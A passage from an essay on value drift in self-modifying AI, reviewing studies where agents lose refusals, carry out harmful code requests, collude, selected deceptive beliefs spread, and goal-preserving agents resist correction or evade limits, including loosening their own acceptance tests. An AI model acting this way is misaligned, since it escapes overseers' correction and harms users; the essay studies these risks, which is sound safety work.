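The remedy depends on why the gain and the loss occur together. If the rewrite combines two separate edits, the system can keep the better negotiating tactics and restore the missing sentence. If the better prices come from exploiting suppliers' mistakes, a single edit produces both effects, and someone has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss.

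OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real and mostly harmless case that resembles hitchhiking. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because of how the company had trained a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The training rewarded a playful style, but the reward accidentally tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. In ChatGPT, the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of the answers but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

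The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Some of the models' own answers then became training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it picked up the habit too. Mentioning goblins is a quirk of style and hardly a value, but the habit spread to situations where it had not been rewarded, and to a later model.

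Training a model in a useful skill can also affect its safety. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 213 fine-tuned versions of two language models with the originals. The fine-tuning tasks were not necessarily harmful, but the fine-tuned versions were riskier on average in many categories of misbehaviour. The size of the shift varied between categories and between the two models, so a single overall safety score would hide much of this variation.

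### Harm outside the test

A change can also be neutral on everything the test measures and harmful elsewhere, as in the earlier example of misleading suppliers. Lethal mutations that act only late in life are a biological counterpart. A shift in environment can have a similar effect. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* uses "senescence" for the tendency of an established variant to lose fitness as conditions fluctuate. Selection favored the variant under the old conditions, but its success there is weak evidence of how it will perform under new ones.

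In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced such a blind spot in language models. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly, for example by praising Nazis. Mixing harmless examples into the training data seemed to prevent this, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether it did.

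Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to standard test questions, including one in which the user was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when it was instructed to format its answers as code, the rate was 25%. Training on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations had a similar result, so an attempt to repair a model can stop misaligned answers on a standard test without removing the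 misalignment.

The experiments were small, and the researchers chose the harmful training data deliberately. The results are good evidence that a language model can pass a standard test and still misbehave in a recognisable kind of situation, but they don't show how often ordinary updates have this effect. An update can also expose an existing weakness. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), a model that researchers had deliberately made fragile became much less safe after further training on harmless data.

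### Eicher's simulation of deceptive beliefs

Repeated selection by a test may favour whatever exploits the test's blind spots. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines this in a simulation without any real language models. Each simulated model is a collection of abstract "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal, which is its contribution to the model's test score, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

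The correlation ρ between signal and true value measures how informative the test is. If both numbers follow normal distributions with mean zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

**1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)**

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when the signal is unrelated to the true value (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ = 0.8, and zero when ρ = 1. Selection raised the average share to about 35% when ρ = 0, but the share stayed at zero when ρ = 1. Stronger selection for high test scores made the populations settle sooner but hardly affected the final share.

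Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters. On average, benign beliefs had a high signal and a high true value, neutral beliefs had low values of both, and deceptive beliefs had the same high signal as benign ones but a clearly negative true value. When the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the pool, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, and when it made up 50%, about 55% were.

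The actual increase is smaller than the difference between 10% and 32%, because the two figures count different things. The first counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the second counts beliefs from any cluster that have a positive signal and a negative true value. Some beliefs in the neutral cluster fit this description from the start, because the cluster's average true value is only slightly above zero.

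The test can't remove the deceptive cluster because deceptive beliefs score as well as benign ones. Suppose a pool consists of 10% deceptive, 45% benign and 45% neutral beliefs. If selection eliminated all the neutral beliefs, the deceptive share would rise to 18% (10/55), and the benign share would grow by the same factor, to 82%.

Eicher also compared several ways of improving the outcome. Adaptive testing, which replaces some test questions with new ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs, slightly lowered the average true value when used by itself. Using an evaluator whose signal gradually became more closely correlated with true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the test score, and the gain in true value was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

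The best results came from combining adaptive tests, an improving evaluator and mutation, which replaces some of a model's beliefs with random ones from the pool. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points, the true value rose, and the test score stayed about the same. This is plausibly because selection without mutation can only choose among the models that existed at the start, which limits how much a better test can help. But mutation alone mainly raised test scores, and Eicher did not try the three measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

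In Eicher's model, deceptive beliefs became more common on average because they earned high test scores, which is selection on an imperfect measure. Eicher nevertheless describes the model as neutral, because a belief's true value has no direct effect on reproduction, and attributes much of the outcome in runs without mutation to genetic drift. Drift does influence which beliefs survive in a particular run, and a larger population would weaken it, but selection would still favour beliefs that score well and do harm.

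## Would a system that cares about its goals prevent the drift itself?

In the examples and simulations so far, every modification that passed a test comparing scores took effect, and nothing in the system resisted the change. A more capable system might judge each proposal by its own goals and refuse any that would alter them. If it did this well enough, its values could survive any number of self-modifications.

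Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their goals in this way. Suppose a system that loves books considers a change that would make it want to burn them. It predicts that it would burn books after the change, and it can judge that outcome only by its present goals. By those goals the outcome is terrible, so it rejects the change. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal, such as winning at chess.

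Omohundro also expected such systems to modify themselves carefully. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he points out that a self-modification affects everything a system does from then on, so even a subtle change of goals could be very harmful. Before changing anything, a system would therefore study itself in detail and spell out goals that its designers had left implicit in the code. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a system might adopt a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and reveal it to deter potential attackers.

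The argument assumes that the system uses its own goals to decide which proposals to adopt, but the purchasing system uses a score. The argument also assumes that the system can foresee how a proposal will affect its goals, reliably chooses the best option, and keeps judging by the same goals.

### A proof for perfect agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent chooses two things at every step: what to do in the world, and which policy (a rule for choosing actions) it will use at the next step. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. A score k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1. The whole future is therefore worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

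What such an agent does depends on which utility function it uses to score the future, and on which policy it expects to be acting then. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects future actions to come from | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Its present or future policy | Switches to goals that are trivially easy to meet |
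| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its future policy | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals |

Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent might or might not use it, because it assumes that it will go on playing as before. The realistic agent predicts that its successor would have no reason to win, considers the resulting losses bad, and doesn't use the bug.

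The proof is about a realistic agent that starts with the best possible policy. If a successor would act worse by the original goals in some situation that could arise, handing over to it has a lower expected value than staying the same, so the agent doesn't do it. Every successor it chooses is therefore as good as the original by the original goals. The same reasoning applies to each successor's choice of its own successor. The agent can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its code, if its decisions stay equally good.

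### Agents that choose slightly worse than the best

No real system always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's choice at the start is worth up to ε less than the best possible one. They proved that the version in charge at step t can then lose, on average, up to

**min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))**

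of the value still attainable from that step onwards. The first term follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, and this must not exceed ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the value of a perfect future, and no agent can lose more than that.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a perfect future is worth 10, so the initial choice falls short by at most 0.01, a thousandth of that. The bound on the shortfall grows about tenfold every 22 steps, from 0.01 at step 1 to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. At step 67 it reaches its ceiling of 10, which means the agent may be achieving nothing by then.

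Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to the bound. With these numbers, their agent does its job perfectly for 66 steps and then hands over to versions that never do anything useful. Discounted to the start, the loss is 10 × 0.9^66, or 0.0096, which is within the tolerance of 0.01.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that such agents need not perform this badly. The collapse happens because an agent that cares very little about the distant future has little reason to protect its goals there, not because many small errors add up. With γ = 0.99, the bound takes about 918 steps to reach its ceiling. If every version had to come within ε of the best choice by the original goals when it took charge, the loss would never exceed ε. The theorem requires this only of the first version.

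Agents that choose perfectly but have imperfect knowledge do much better. If an agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 per step, it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10. If its probabilities for what will happen next are wrong by up to one percentage point, it can lose about 1.65. These losses are as large at step 1,000 as at step 1, because a perfect chooser with a slightly wrong goal preserves that goal exactly.

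This result deals with the agent's knowledge of the world, the goal and the discount factor, but both papers also assume that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do to its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax this assumption. An agent that misjudges how a rewrite will affect it would choose a worse successor than it could have, so the guarantee fails for it as it does for other imperfect choosers.

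A system that cares about its goals could still drift, because it could fail to notice small harms. Suppose the purchasing system valued honesty and used its own noisy test to protect it. Caring about honesty would not make the test more precise, and a loss of 0.02 points would still pass about 49% of the time. But it could lead the system to run more test tasks or refuse changes that bring hardly any benefit, and either would make unnoticed harm less likely.

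### Gandhi and the pills

The goals a system uses to judge modifications may also change as it modifies itself. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses, as Omohundro's argument predicts. The next offer is a million dollars for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he could save lives by giving the money to charity and would still be a thorough pacifist.

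After careful thought, Gandhi might be willing to take five pills that each remove one percentage point of his reluctance to kill, and no more. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance. Because he cares a little less about pacifism, he is comfortable with going down to 90%. If each version accepts a further five points, the last one has no reluctance left and kills everyone in sight.

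*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to an AI system that can make decisions faster by weakening one of its constraints. The original system is sure that keeping 95% of the constraint is safe. The next version makes the same judgement about its own weakened constraint, which leaves 90.25% of the original strength. Less than half is left after 14 rounds, and less than a tenth after 45.

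These stories don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. Gandhi makes the ignorant agent's mistake, because he evaluates the first pill as if his present self would also decide about the sixth. If he foresaw the whole sequence, he would refuse the first pill or arrange in advance to stop at five. So the dispute is about how much foresight to expect from an agent.

*Schelling Shifts* is pessimistic that a system could prevent the drift, even if it cared about its goals. The system would have to predict how weakening a value would affect its successor's willingness to weaken it further, and the successor may be more intelligent and reason differently. The effect might appear only ten versions later. In one of the post's examples, a system gradually comes to understand human well-being in terms of brain chemistry. This causes no bad behaviour until the system is able to drug the whole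 human race into permanent euphoria.

A reader of the post replied that almost any AI would be fully committed to avoiding value drift, so people needn't solve the problem for it. The reader made an exception for a system that begins to improve itself while it is still far less capable than a person, but argued that such a system should have no reason to change its values anyway. The author answered that a system with human-level ability could also wrongly believe a small adjustment was safe, and that competing developers might let it make the change.

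A system that cares about its goals probably has an incentive to prevent drift, but it can't simply leave its values alone, because a language model doesn't store them separately from everything else. As described earlier, fine-tuning for a particular task can also affect safety, so a system that modifies itself only to get better at its job may change its values without editing anything labelled as a value.

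### Changed attitudes and unnoticed steps

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) distinguishes several ways that people end up accepting laws they would once have opposed. In one, the attitude-altering slope, each step changes what people think of the next. In another, the small-change-tolerance slope, people's attitudes stay the same, but each step seems too minor to be worth resisting.

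A manager who signs a thousand harmless-looking revisions of the purchasing system is on a slope of small-change tolerance. If someone adds up the revisions and shows her the total, she can still be shocked and undo them. Gandhi is on an attitude-altering slope. Once he is down to 40% of his original reluctance, showing him the total achieves little because he no longer minds very much.

Volokh's explanation of why people tolerate small changes fits human reviewers of AI updates well. People have limited time, so they ignore small matters or defer to experts, and they don't like to seem petty. As a possible defence, he suggests a presumption against even small changes unless the benefit is really large. A reviewer who followed this rule would adopt fewer proposals, so there would be fewer chances for harm to go unnoticed, but the reviewer would also reject many useful changes.

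Reviewers may also come to see each version as the normal starting point. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the subjects preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one. When an expensive camera was added to the choices, 72% chose the mid-priced one. Similarly, a proposal that once looked extreme can seem moderate after earlier steps have shifted the range of options.

### Changes that loosen the test

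A system that can edit its own acceptance test can drift through small changes to that test alone. A ceiling on misbehavior limits the total harm only if the system can't keep raising it. Suppose the purchasing system may misbehave in at most 5% of the relevant test tasks, but each proposal may raise this ceiling by up to a tenth of its current level. After 25 proposals that each raise it by the full tenth, the ceiling is above 50%.

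The test is also badly suited to catching this. Raising the ceiling doesn't make the system misbehave on any task, so comparing the old and new versions reveals no harm. The harm comes from later proposals that the stricter rule would have stopped. A realistic agent would take those proposals into account, but they don't show up in a test of present behaviour.

Experience may seem to justify loosening the test further. Volokh describes an "erroneous evaluation" slope, on which people credit a policy with good results it didn't cause, or overlook its drawbacks because the benefits are easier to measure. If the purchasing system cuts its safety test in half, it can try out more proposals per week, and it records fewer failures because it runs fewer tests, so the cut looks like a success. Volokh adds that the people who evaluate a policy are often the ones who wanted it, and a system that evaluates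 its own changes is in the same position.

### Fixed limits

Alexander recommends that Gandhi commit to a limit before taking the first pill. He could swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls the limit of five a Schelling fence, a somewhat arbitrary line that holds because everyone involved treats it as special.

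Alexander uses an example from his own life to explain why such a line can work. He is playing a computer game and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and at ten past, another ten seem just as harmless. But if he sees the choice as stopping at midnight or probably playing all night, he turns the computer off. Midnight works as the limit because it stands out from times like ten past.

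However, Alexander notes that the 95% Gandhi will be eager to make a similar commitment at 90%. An oath that only the later Gandhi can enforce is therefore weak, and the friend matters more. Developers can play the friend's part for an AI system by keeping the limit where the system cannot edit it.

Omohundro doubts that barriers can stop a powerful system that wants to get past them. If it cannot change its own code, it might build other agents to do the forbidden work or add a new layer of software on top of the old one. His warning concerns systems that want to change, so a limit is safest if people set it while the system still agrees with it. The limit also has to apply to something people can measure. They can easily count pills, but nobody can yet reliably measure whether an agent has become 5% less honest.

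### Exact copies as judges

Unlike Gandhi, a digital system can have an exact copy of its original self judge every later proposal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of goals perfectly. Institutions built on such systems could then competently pursue those goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

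Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares consulting the original minds to a change in how the United States interprets its constitution. The country could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who helped write the document, and treat their answers as final instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Having an unaltered original approve each change is a strong reply to the story of the pills. An unaltered Gandhi would allow five pills and refuse the sixth, provided he knew how many his altered copy had already taken. If he only had to say whether one more pill made much difference, he might approve them all. So the original has to judge the total change since it was copied, as well as the latest step.

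Copies preserve the judge's values but don't improve its judgement. The original purchasing system is no better than its successors at detecting a loss of 0.02 points, and a thousand identical copies would share its blind spots. It may also fail to understand proposals from a much more capable successor, and would then depend on the successor's description of them. Someone also has to make sure that its verdict is acted on.

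### Agents that want to be corrected

A system that protects its original goals also protects any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly, for agents that help people find and fix the agents' mistakes and stay in control.

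Christiano argues that corrigible agents would tend to repair value drift. Suppose the managers want the purchasing system to give honesty a certain weight, and the system gives it only 98% of that weight. A goal-preserving system would try to pass on the 98%, and its successor might lose a little more. A corrigible system would try to give its successor the weight the managers want, even though it falls short itself. Errors then shrink over time instead of building up.

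Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to a balance beam, from which a system could fall at any moment, and his own to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path. He also expects agents to normally have goals that refer to their own goals, whereas Omohundro treated such goals as odd exceptions. An agent that acts on people's wishes will leave its goals open to correction if people want that.

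Christiano's argument is informal, and he makes an exception for value drift large enough to destroy corrigibility. This exception may matter more than it seems, because self-modifications can weaken a system's willingness to be corrected, and each loss of willingness also weakens the system's tendency to repair that loss. Christiano warns that corrigibility is especially fragile in an agent that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term values, since even a slight disagreement would make the agent and people adversaries.

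A corrigible system also follows its overseers, who can change too. In the earlier example, it would have changed along with the managers as they got used to silence counting as approval.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a way to build goals that give an agent no reason to resist updates. In training, the agent's reward for an action depends on how well the action would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates, so it gains nothing by actually rejecting one. The resulting goals led to corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given them in their prompts. The goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, which is useful but doesn't prevent unintended changes.

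### When a change of values is an improvement

A system that never changed its values would avoid value drift, but it could never correct those values either. If they were wrong, preserving them for millions of years would be a disaster. Some systems are supposed to learn what people want while they operate. Everitt and colleagues note that if this learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn it off, because a successor with different goals would serve the agent's present goals less well.

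Another reader of *Schelling Shifts* argued that a value may change because it conflicts with the system's other values, and that the original value may have been the mistake. The reader added that preventing every such change might make the system less general. It is hard to tell this kind of change from the kind Gandhi underwent, because in both cases the later version approves of itself.

Volokh discusses the same problem in politics, where people disagree about whether a change of view is learning or desensitisation. He concludes that it can make sense to risk a slope towards something we now oppose if we have reason to doubt our present judgement and are fairly confident that whatever persuades others later would persuade us too. Developers could check the second condition by giving an exact copy of the original system the later version's evidence and arguments and seeing whether it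 comes to agree. Gandhi, for example, would presumably not be persuaded by his murderous successor. But a sufficiently capable successor might persuade the original of almost anything, so the original's agreement would be convincing only if people could follow the arguments themselves.

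## Has this kind of drift been observed in AI systems?

Researchers have repeatedly found that AI agents become less safe as they modify themselves, even when nobody attacks them. It is much less clear whether this can happen through many small updates that each pass a safety test, because few experiments have included such a test.

An experiment would be good evidence of value drift if it met four conditions. It should have no attacker, since someone who plants instructions or poisons data is changing the system deliberately. Each update should have to pass a check before it is accepted, or the experiment shows only what happens without one. Researchers should measure safety repeatedly over many rounds, because comparing only the start and the finish can't distinguish a slow decline from one bad update. A copy that doesn't modify itself should take the same tests, to help rule out harder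 tests or random fluctuation as the explanation.

Even a clear decline can have different causes, and repeated runs help separate them. If random changes accumulate, runs from the same starting point should end up with different values. If the proposals have a consistent bias, most runs should change in the same direction, even when the system accepts every proposal. If the cause is selection on a flawed score, changing the score should change the direction of the drift.

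### The misevolution study

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the word "misevolution" for self-modification that leads to unintended harm. They looked for it in agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow, and found safety problems with all four kinds of change.

To study changes to the model, researchers tested systems that generate their own training tasks. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a language model invents coding problems and learns from trying to solve them. Every model they tested was less safe after training on data it had generated. An agent that operates a computer and trains on its own failures lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions, and it clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

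In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser revised another agent's sequence of steps over 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the version that solved the most programming problems. That version made three attempts at each task and combined them, which looked innocuous. But the combining step could favour a more detailed attempt over a safer one, such as working malicious code over a harmless imitation.

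| Part that changed | Response to harmful coding requests | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The repairs in the table were short instructions added to the agents' prompts. One agent was told to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, and the other was told to pay attention to safety in the last step of its workflow. Both repairs helped, but neither agent came close to its original level. Shao and colleagues also gave the self-trained models an extra round of safety training, which raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score.

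Undoing a change to one part of an agent may not undo its effects on other parts. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent received a new self-description that favoured quick, decisive action, and then accumulated memories while using it. Restoring the original, more cautious self-description did not restore the original behaviour as long as the memories remained. The researcher made the first change on purpose, so this was not value drift, but drift could be hard to reverse for the same reason.

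The tool experiments provide less evidence about accumulation. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. An agent could create a tool during the first task, and using it carelessly in the second was dangerous. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but each case involved only one tool and one reuse. Another experiment did in effect include an attacker, because the researchers hid malicious code in software that the agents considered adopting. The best model refused only 7% of this software at first, and 69% when the prompt told it to check for safety.

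Most of these results compare only two points in time, but Shao and colleagues also tracked safety over time in two experiments. In the first, they trained two seven-billion-parameter models with the Absolute-Zero method for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. In the second, they followed a customer-service agent with a growing memory for 100 rounds, and its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

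The collapse at round 60 is a single failure that an investigator can trace and remove. The self-training curves look more like an accumulation of small changes. Because both models became less safe, a consistent bias is more likely than random change. However, the training rewarded success at coding. Without runs that used a different reward, we cannot tell from the curves whether the training process was itself biased or whether selecting on a score that ignored safety caused the harm.

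### Agents with an unchanged twin

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-modifying agent with a twin that could not modify itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could update either its instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switched off updates and gave it five safety tests.

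With three language models, this made 720 safety tests. The self-modifying agents failed 316 of them (44%), and their twins failed none. The contrast is so stark because the researchers had a program repeatedly rewrite the tasks to find cases in which the self-modifying agent failed and its twin did not. Across all 3,435 versions of the safety tests from this search, the self-modifying agents failed 32% and the twins 24%. Even this gap may be larger than it would be in ordinary use, since the program was searching for tasks that would produce one.

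The wider count still supports a real effect. The self-modifying agent alone failed in 514 cases, and the twin alone failed in 242. In the selected cases, updates to tools led to the most failures, at 56%, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Other updates turned something useful in one task into a rule for all future tasks. Each update helped where the agent first adopted it, so these harms fall outside the original test.

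Selection on an incomplete score is a plausible explanation, since the agents received feedback on task completion but never on safety. In the selected cases, they also completed 47% of the test tasks, compared with 36% for their twins. But the researchers had chosen the tasks to encourage particular kinds of updates, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary work would encourage them. Each agent also had only five tasks in which to modify itself, with up to three attempts at each, and the final safety tests came after the last task. The experiment by Das and colleagues therefore has a good control but doesn't show how safety changed as updates accumulated.

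### Longer runs

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots safety for agents whose memories grew while their models stayed the same. After each task, an agent wrote down what it had learned, and before the next one it retrieved a few relevant lessons. All the tasks they learned from were harmless, but agents built on seven different models became less safe.

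For example, an agent using GPT-4o carried out 37 of 100 harmful browser tasks before it had any lessons and 51 afterwards. Longer prompts can affect a model whatever they contain, so the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The agent carried out 38 of the tasks with those instructions, so the content of the lessons probably caused the increase.

In most runs, unsafe behaviour increased early and then stayed at a higher level. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, the share of test cases in which the agent behaved unsafely rose from about 52% to just over 55%. With 657 test cases, each measurement has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between the first and last could be mostly noise. The fact that the share never returned to its starting level is more convincing. If the rise had been spread evenly over the run,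 each step would have added about 0.004 points, which is too little for any acceptance test of ordinary size to detect.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to a consistent bias. Lessons from harmless tasks describe how to get things done but contain no examples of when to refuse. Retrieving more of them at once made agents less safe. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused more harmless requests too. Such a bias could also explain why the curves level off, because an agent normally uses only the three most relevant lessons at a time, however many it has stored.

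Some of the decline in safety came from improved ability rather than changed values. Annotators examined cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated household, 39% of these cases occurred mainly because the lessons helped the agent format its answer correctly. In those cases, the agent had been safe before only because it had failed at the task.

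Another experiment produced a much steeper decline by changing the model itself. In self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would if its prompt contained some extra text. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated this many times, using each updated model as the teacher for the next update. The extra text was a harmless remark such as "Excellent", and the training prompts were 20 harmful requests that the original model did not fulfil.

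One model's compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, and another's rose from 26% to 94%. These figures are from the point in training when the models were most misaligned, excluding models whose answers had become nonsense. Adding "Excellent" to the original models' prompts had not made them more compliant, so the remark would have seemed harmless if tested alone. The training also left the models' performance in mathematics and instruction-following intact, so the final versions would probably have passed an acceptance test that measured only such skills.

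The effect depended on the remark. The models did not become more misaligned when the remark was "Do not help with my request". Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that a remark such as "Excellent" slightly changes which words the model is likely to start its answer with, and that each round amplifies the change. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on those first words. The bias would be consistent, because the same remark pushes the model in the same direction every time.

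In the researchers' preliminary tests, random harmless prompts did not produce misalignment, but harmless prompts selected for their effect did. This is some evidence against the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which predicts that haphazard changes will generally be enough to cause misalignment.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows selection on a flawed reward most clearly. Its agents solved mathematical problems either with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, so an agent that could solve it either way scored higher without the tool. A small model specially trained to use tools learned this from up to five easy problems, then wrongly applied it to hard ones. Its tool use on hard problems fell from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%.

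In a second experiment, Han and colleagues let eight agents earn more by colluding if enough of them joined in, and varied how many were needed. Collusion increased over three rounds when a few colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when many were needed. Since the direction of change depended on which behavior was rewarded, selection is a better explanation here than random accumulation. However, the only thing that changed in these agents was the record of past results in their prompts, and the experiments were short.

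### Runs with little or no drift

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal tested what happens when training neither rewards alignment nor works against it. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it emails that posed a dilemma between obeying the law and protecting itself. In one, an AI system helping a company oppose a law on off-switches for AI can either assess the idea honestly or exaggerate the dangers to preserve its own freedom.

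The Llama model changed little. In the smaller model, gpt-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell. Clymer and colleagues call the results "mixed and inconclusive" and could not explain why the two models differed. Random change might produce a rise followed by a fall, but so might a bias that reverses as training continues, and the results are consistent with both. A steady bias towards misalignment would not normally produce this pattern. The experiment also used a ready-made dataset and no acceptance test, so it shows the effect of neutral training rather than of self-modification.

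*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the longest series of self-written versions. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In each of 54 runs, a model started with an empty prompt, then repeatedly drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and decided whether to adopt it or stop. Most runs had 20 versions or fewer, but Stroganov extended one run with GPT-4o to 101.

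In GPT-4o's runs with the goal of improving itself, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new. Honesty, clarity and curiosity were still among the stated values that recurred across all six models. During the long run, GPT-4o called one revision a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly replaced words such as "Adaptive" with others such as "Dynamic". This resembles neutral evolution, in which a protein's sequence changes but its function doesn't.

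Each model alone decided whether to accept new drafts of its prompt, and some models were much stricter than others. GPT-4o rejected under 4% of its drafts, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% and always decided to stop, usually within three versions. Even so, GPT-4o showed no visible loss of its stated values. One likely reason is that its weights never changed, so the same training shaped every new draft. Stroganov also measured only what the prompts say, and a model can keep the word "honesty" in its prompt while becoming less honest.

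Agents' values can also change without becoming more different from each other. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares coding agents with fixed values to agents that can revise theirs in every round. When the agents could revise their values, the gap between the highest and lowest average final scores was a third as large. On a preliminary reading, the value statements had become longer and more specific to the task. Random changes would tend to make the agents more different, so this pattern suggests that the task moved them in a common direction. The scores measure coding performance, so they do not show whether the new values were better or worse.

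### What the experiments leave open

The main studies meet the four conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Attacker | Check on each update | Repeated measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Only in the test of downloaded software | None for safety | 200 training steps and 100 memory rounds | Original version |
| Das and colleagues | None | Task completion | Only after the last update | Unchanged twin |
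| Zhao and colleagues | None | None for safety | More than 800 steps | Original version and a prompt of equal length |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | None | None | Throughout training | Original model and a different remark |
| Han and colleagues | None | None | Up to five rounds | Same model without the experience |
| Clymer and colleagues | None | None | During fine-tuning | Original model |
| Stroganov | None | The model's own judgement | Up to 101 versions, wording only | Values stated by the models without a prompt |

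The biggest gap is in the column for checks, because none of these studies required every update to pass a separate safety test, although frameworks such as *SAHOO* (2026) are designed to detect drift during self-improvement. The run by So and colleagues mentioned earlier did include an acceptance test, and the agent still lost three safeguards without exceeding its permitted rate of harm. This shows that losses can accumulate despite a test, but three losses are far fewer than the hundreds of tiny steps in the purchasing example.

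Random accumulation has the least support as a cause of the observed harm. The clearest declines seem to come from biased experience or training, or from rewards that left something out. This doesn't show that random accumulation is rare, because its effects would be slow and differ between runs, and experiments with few rounds and repetitions would easily miss them.

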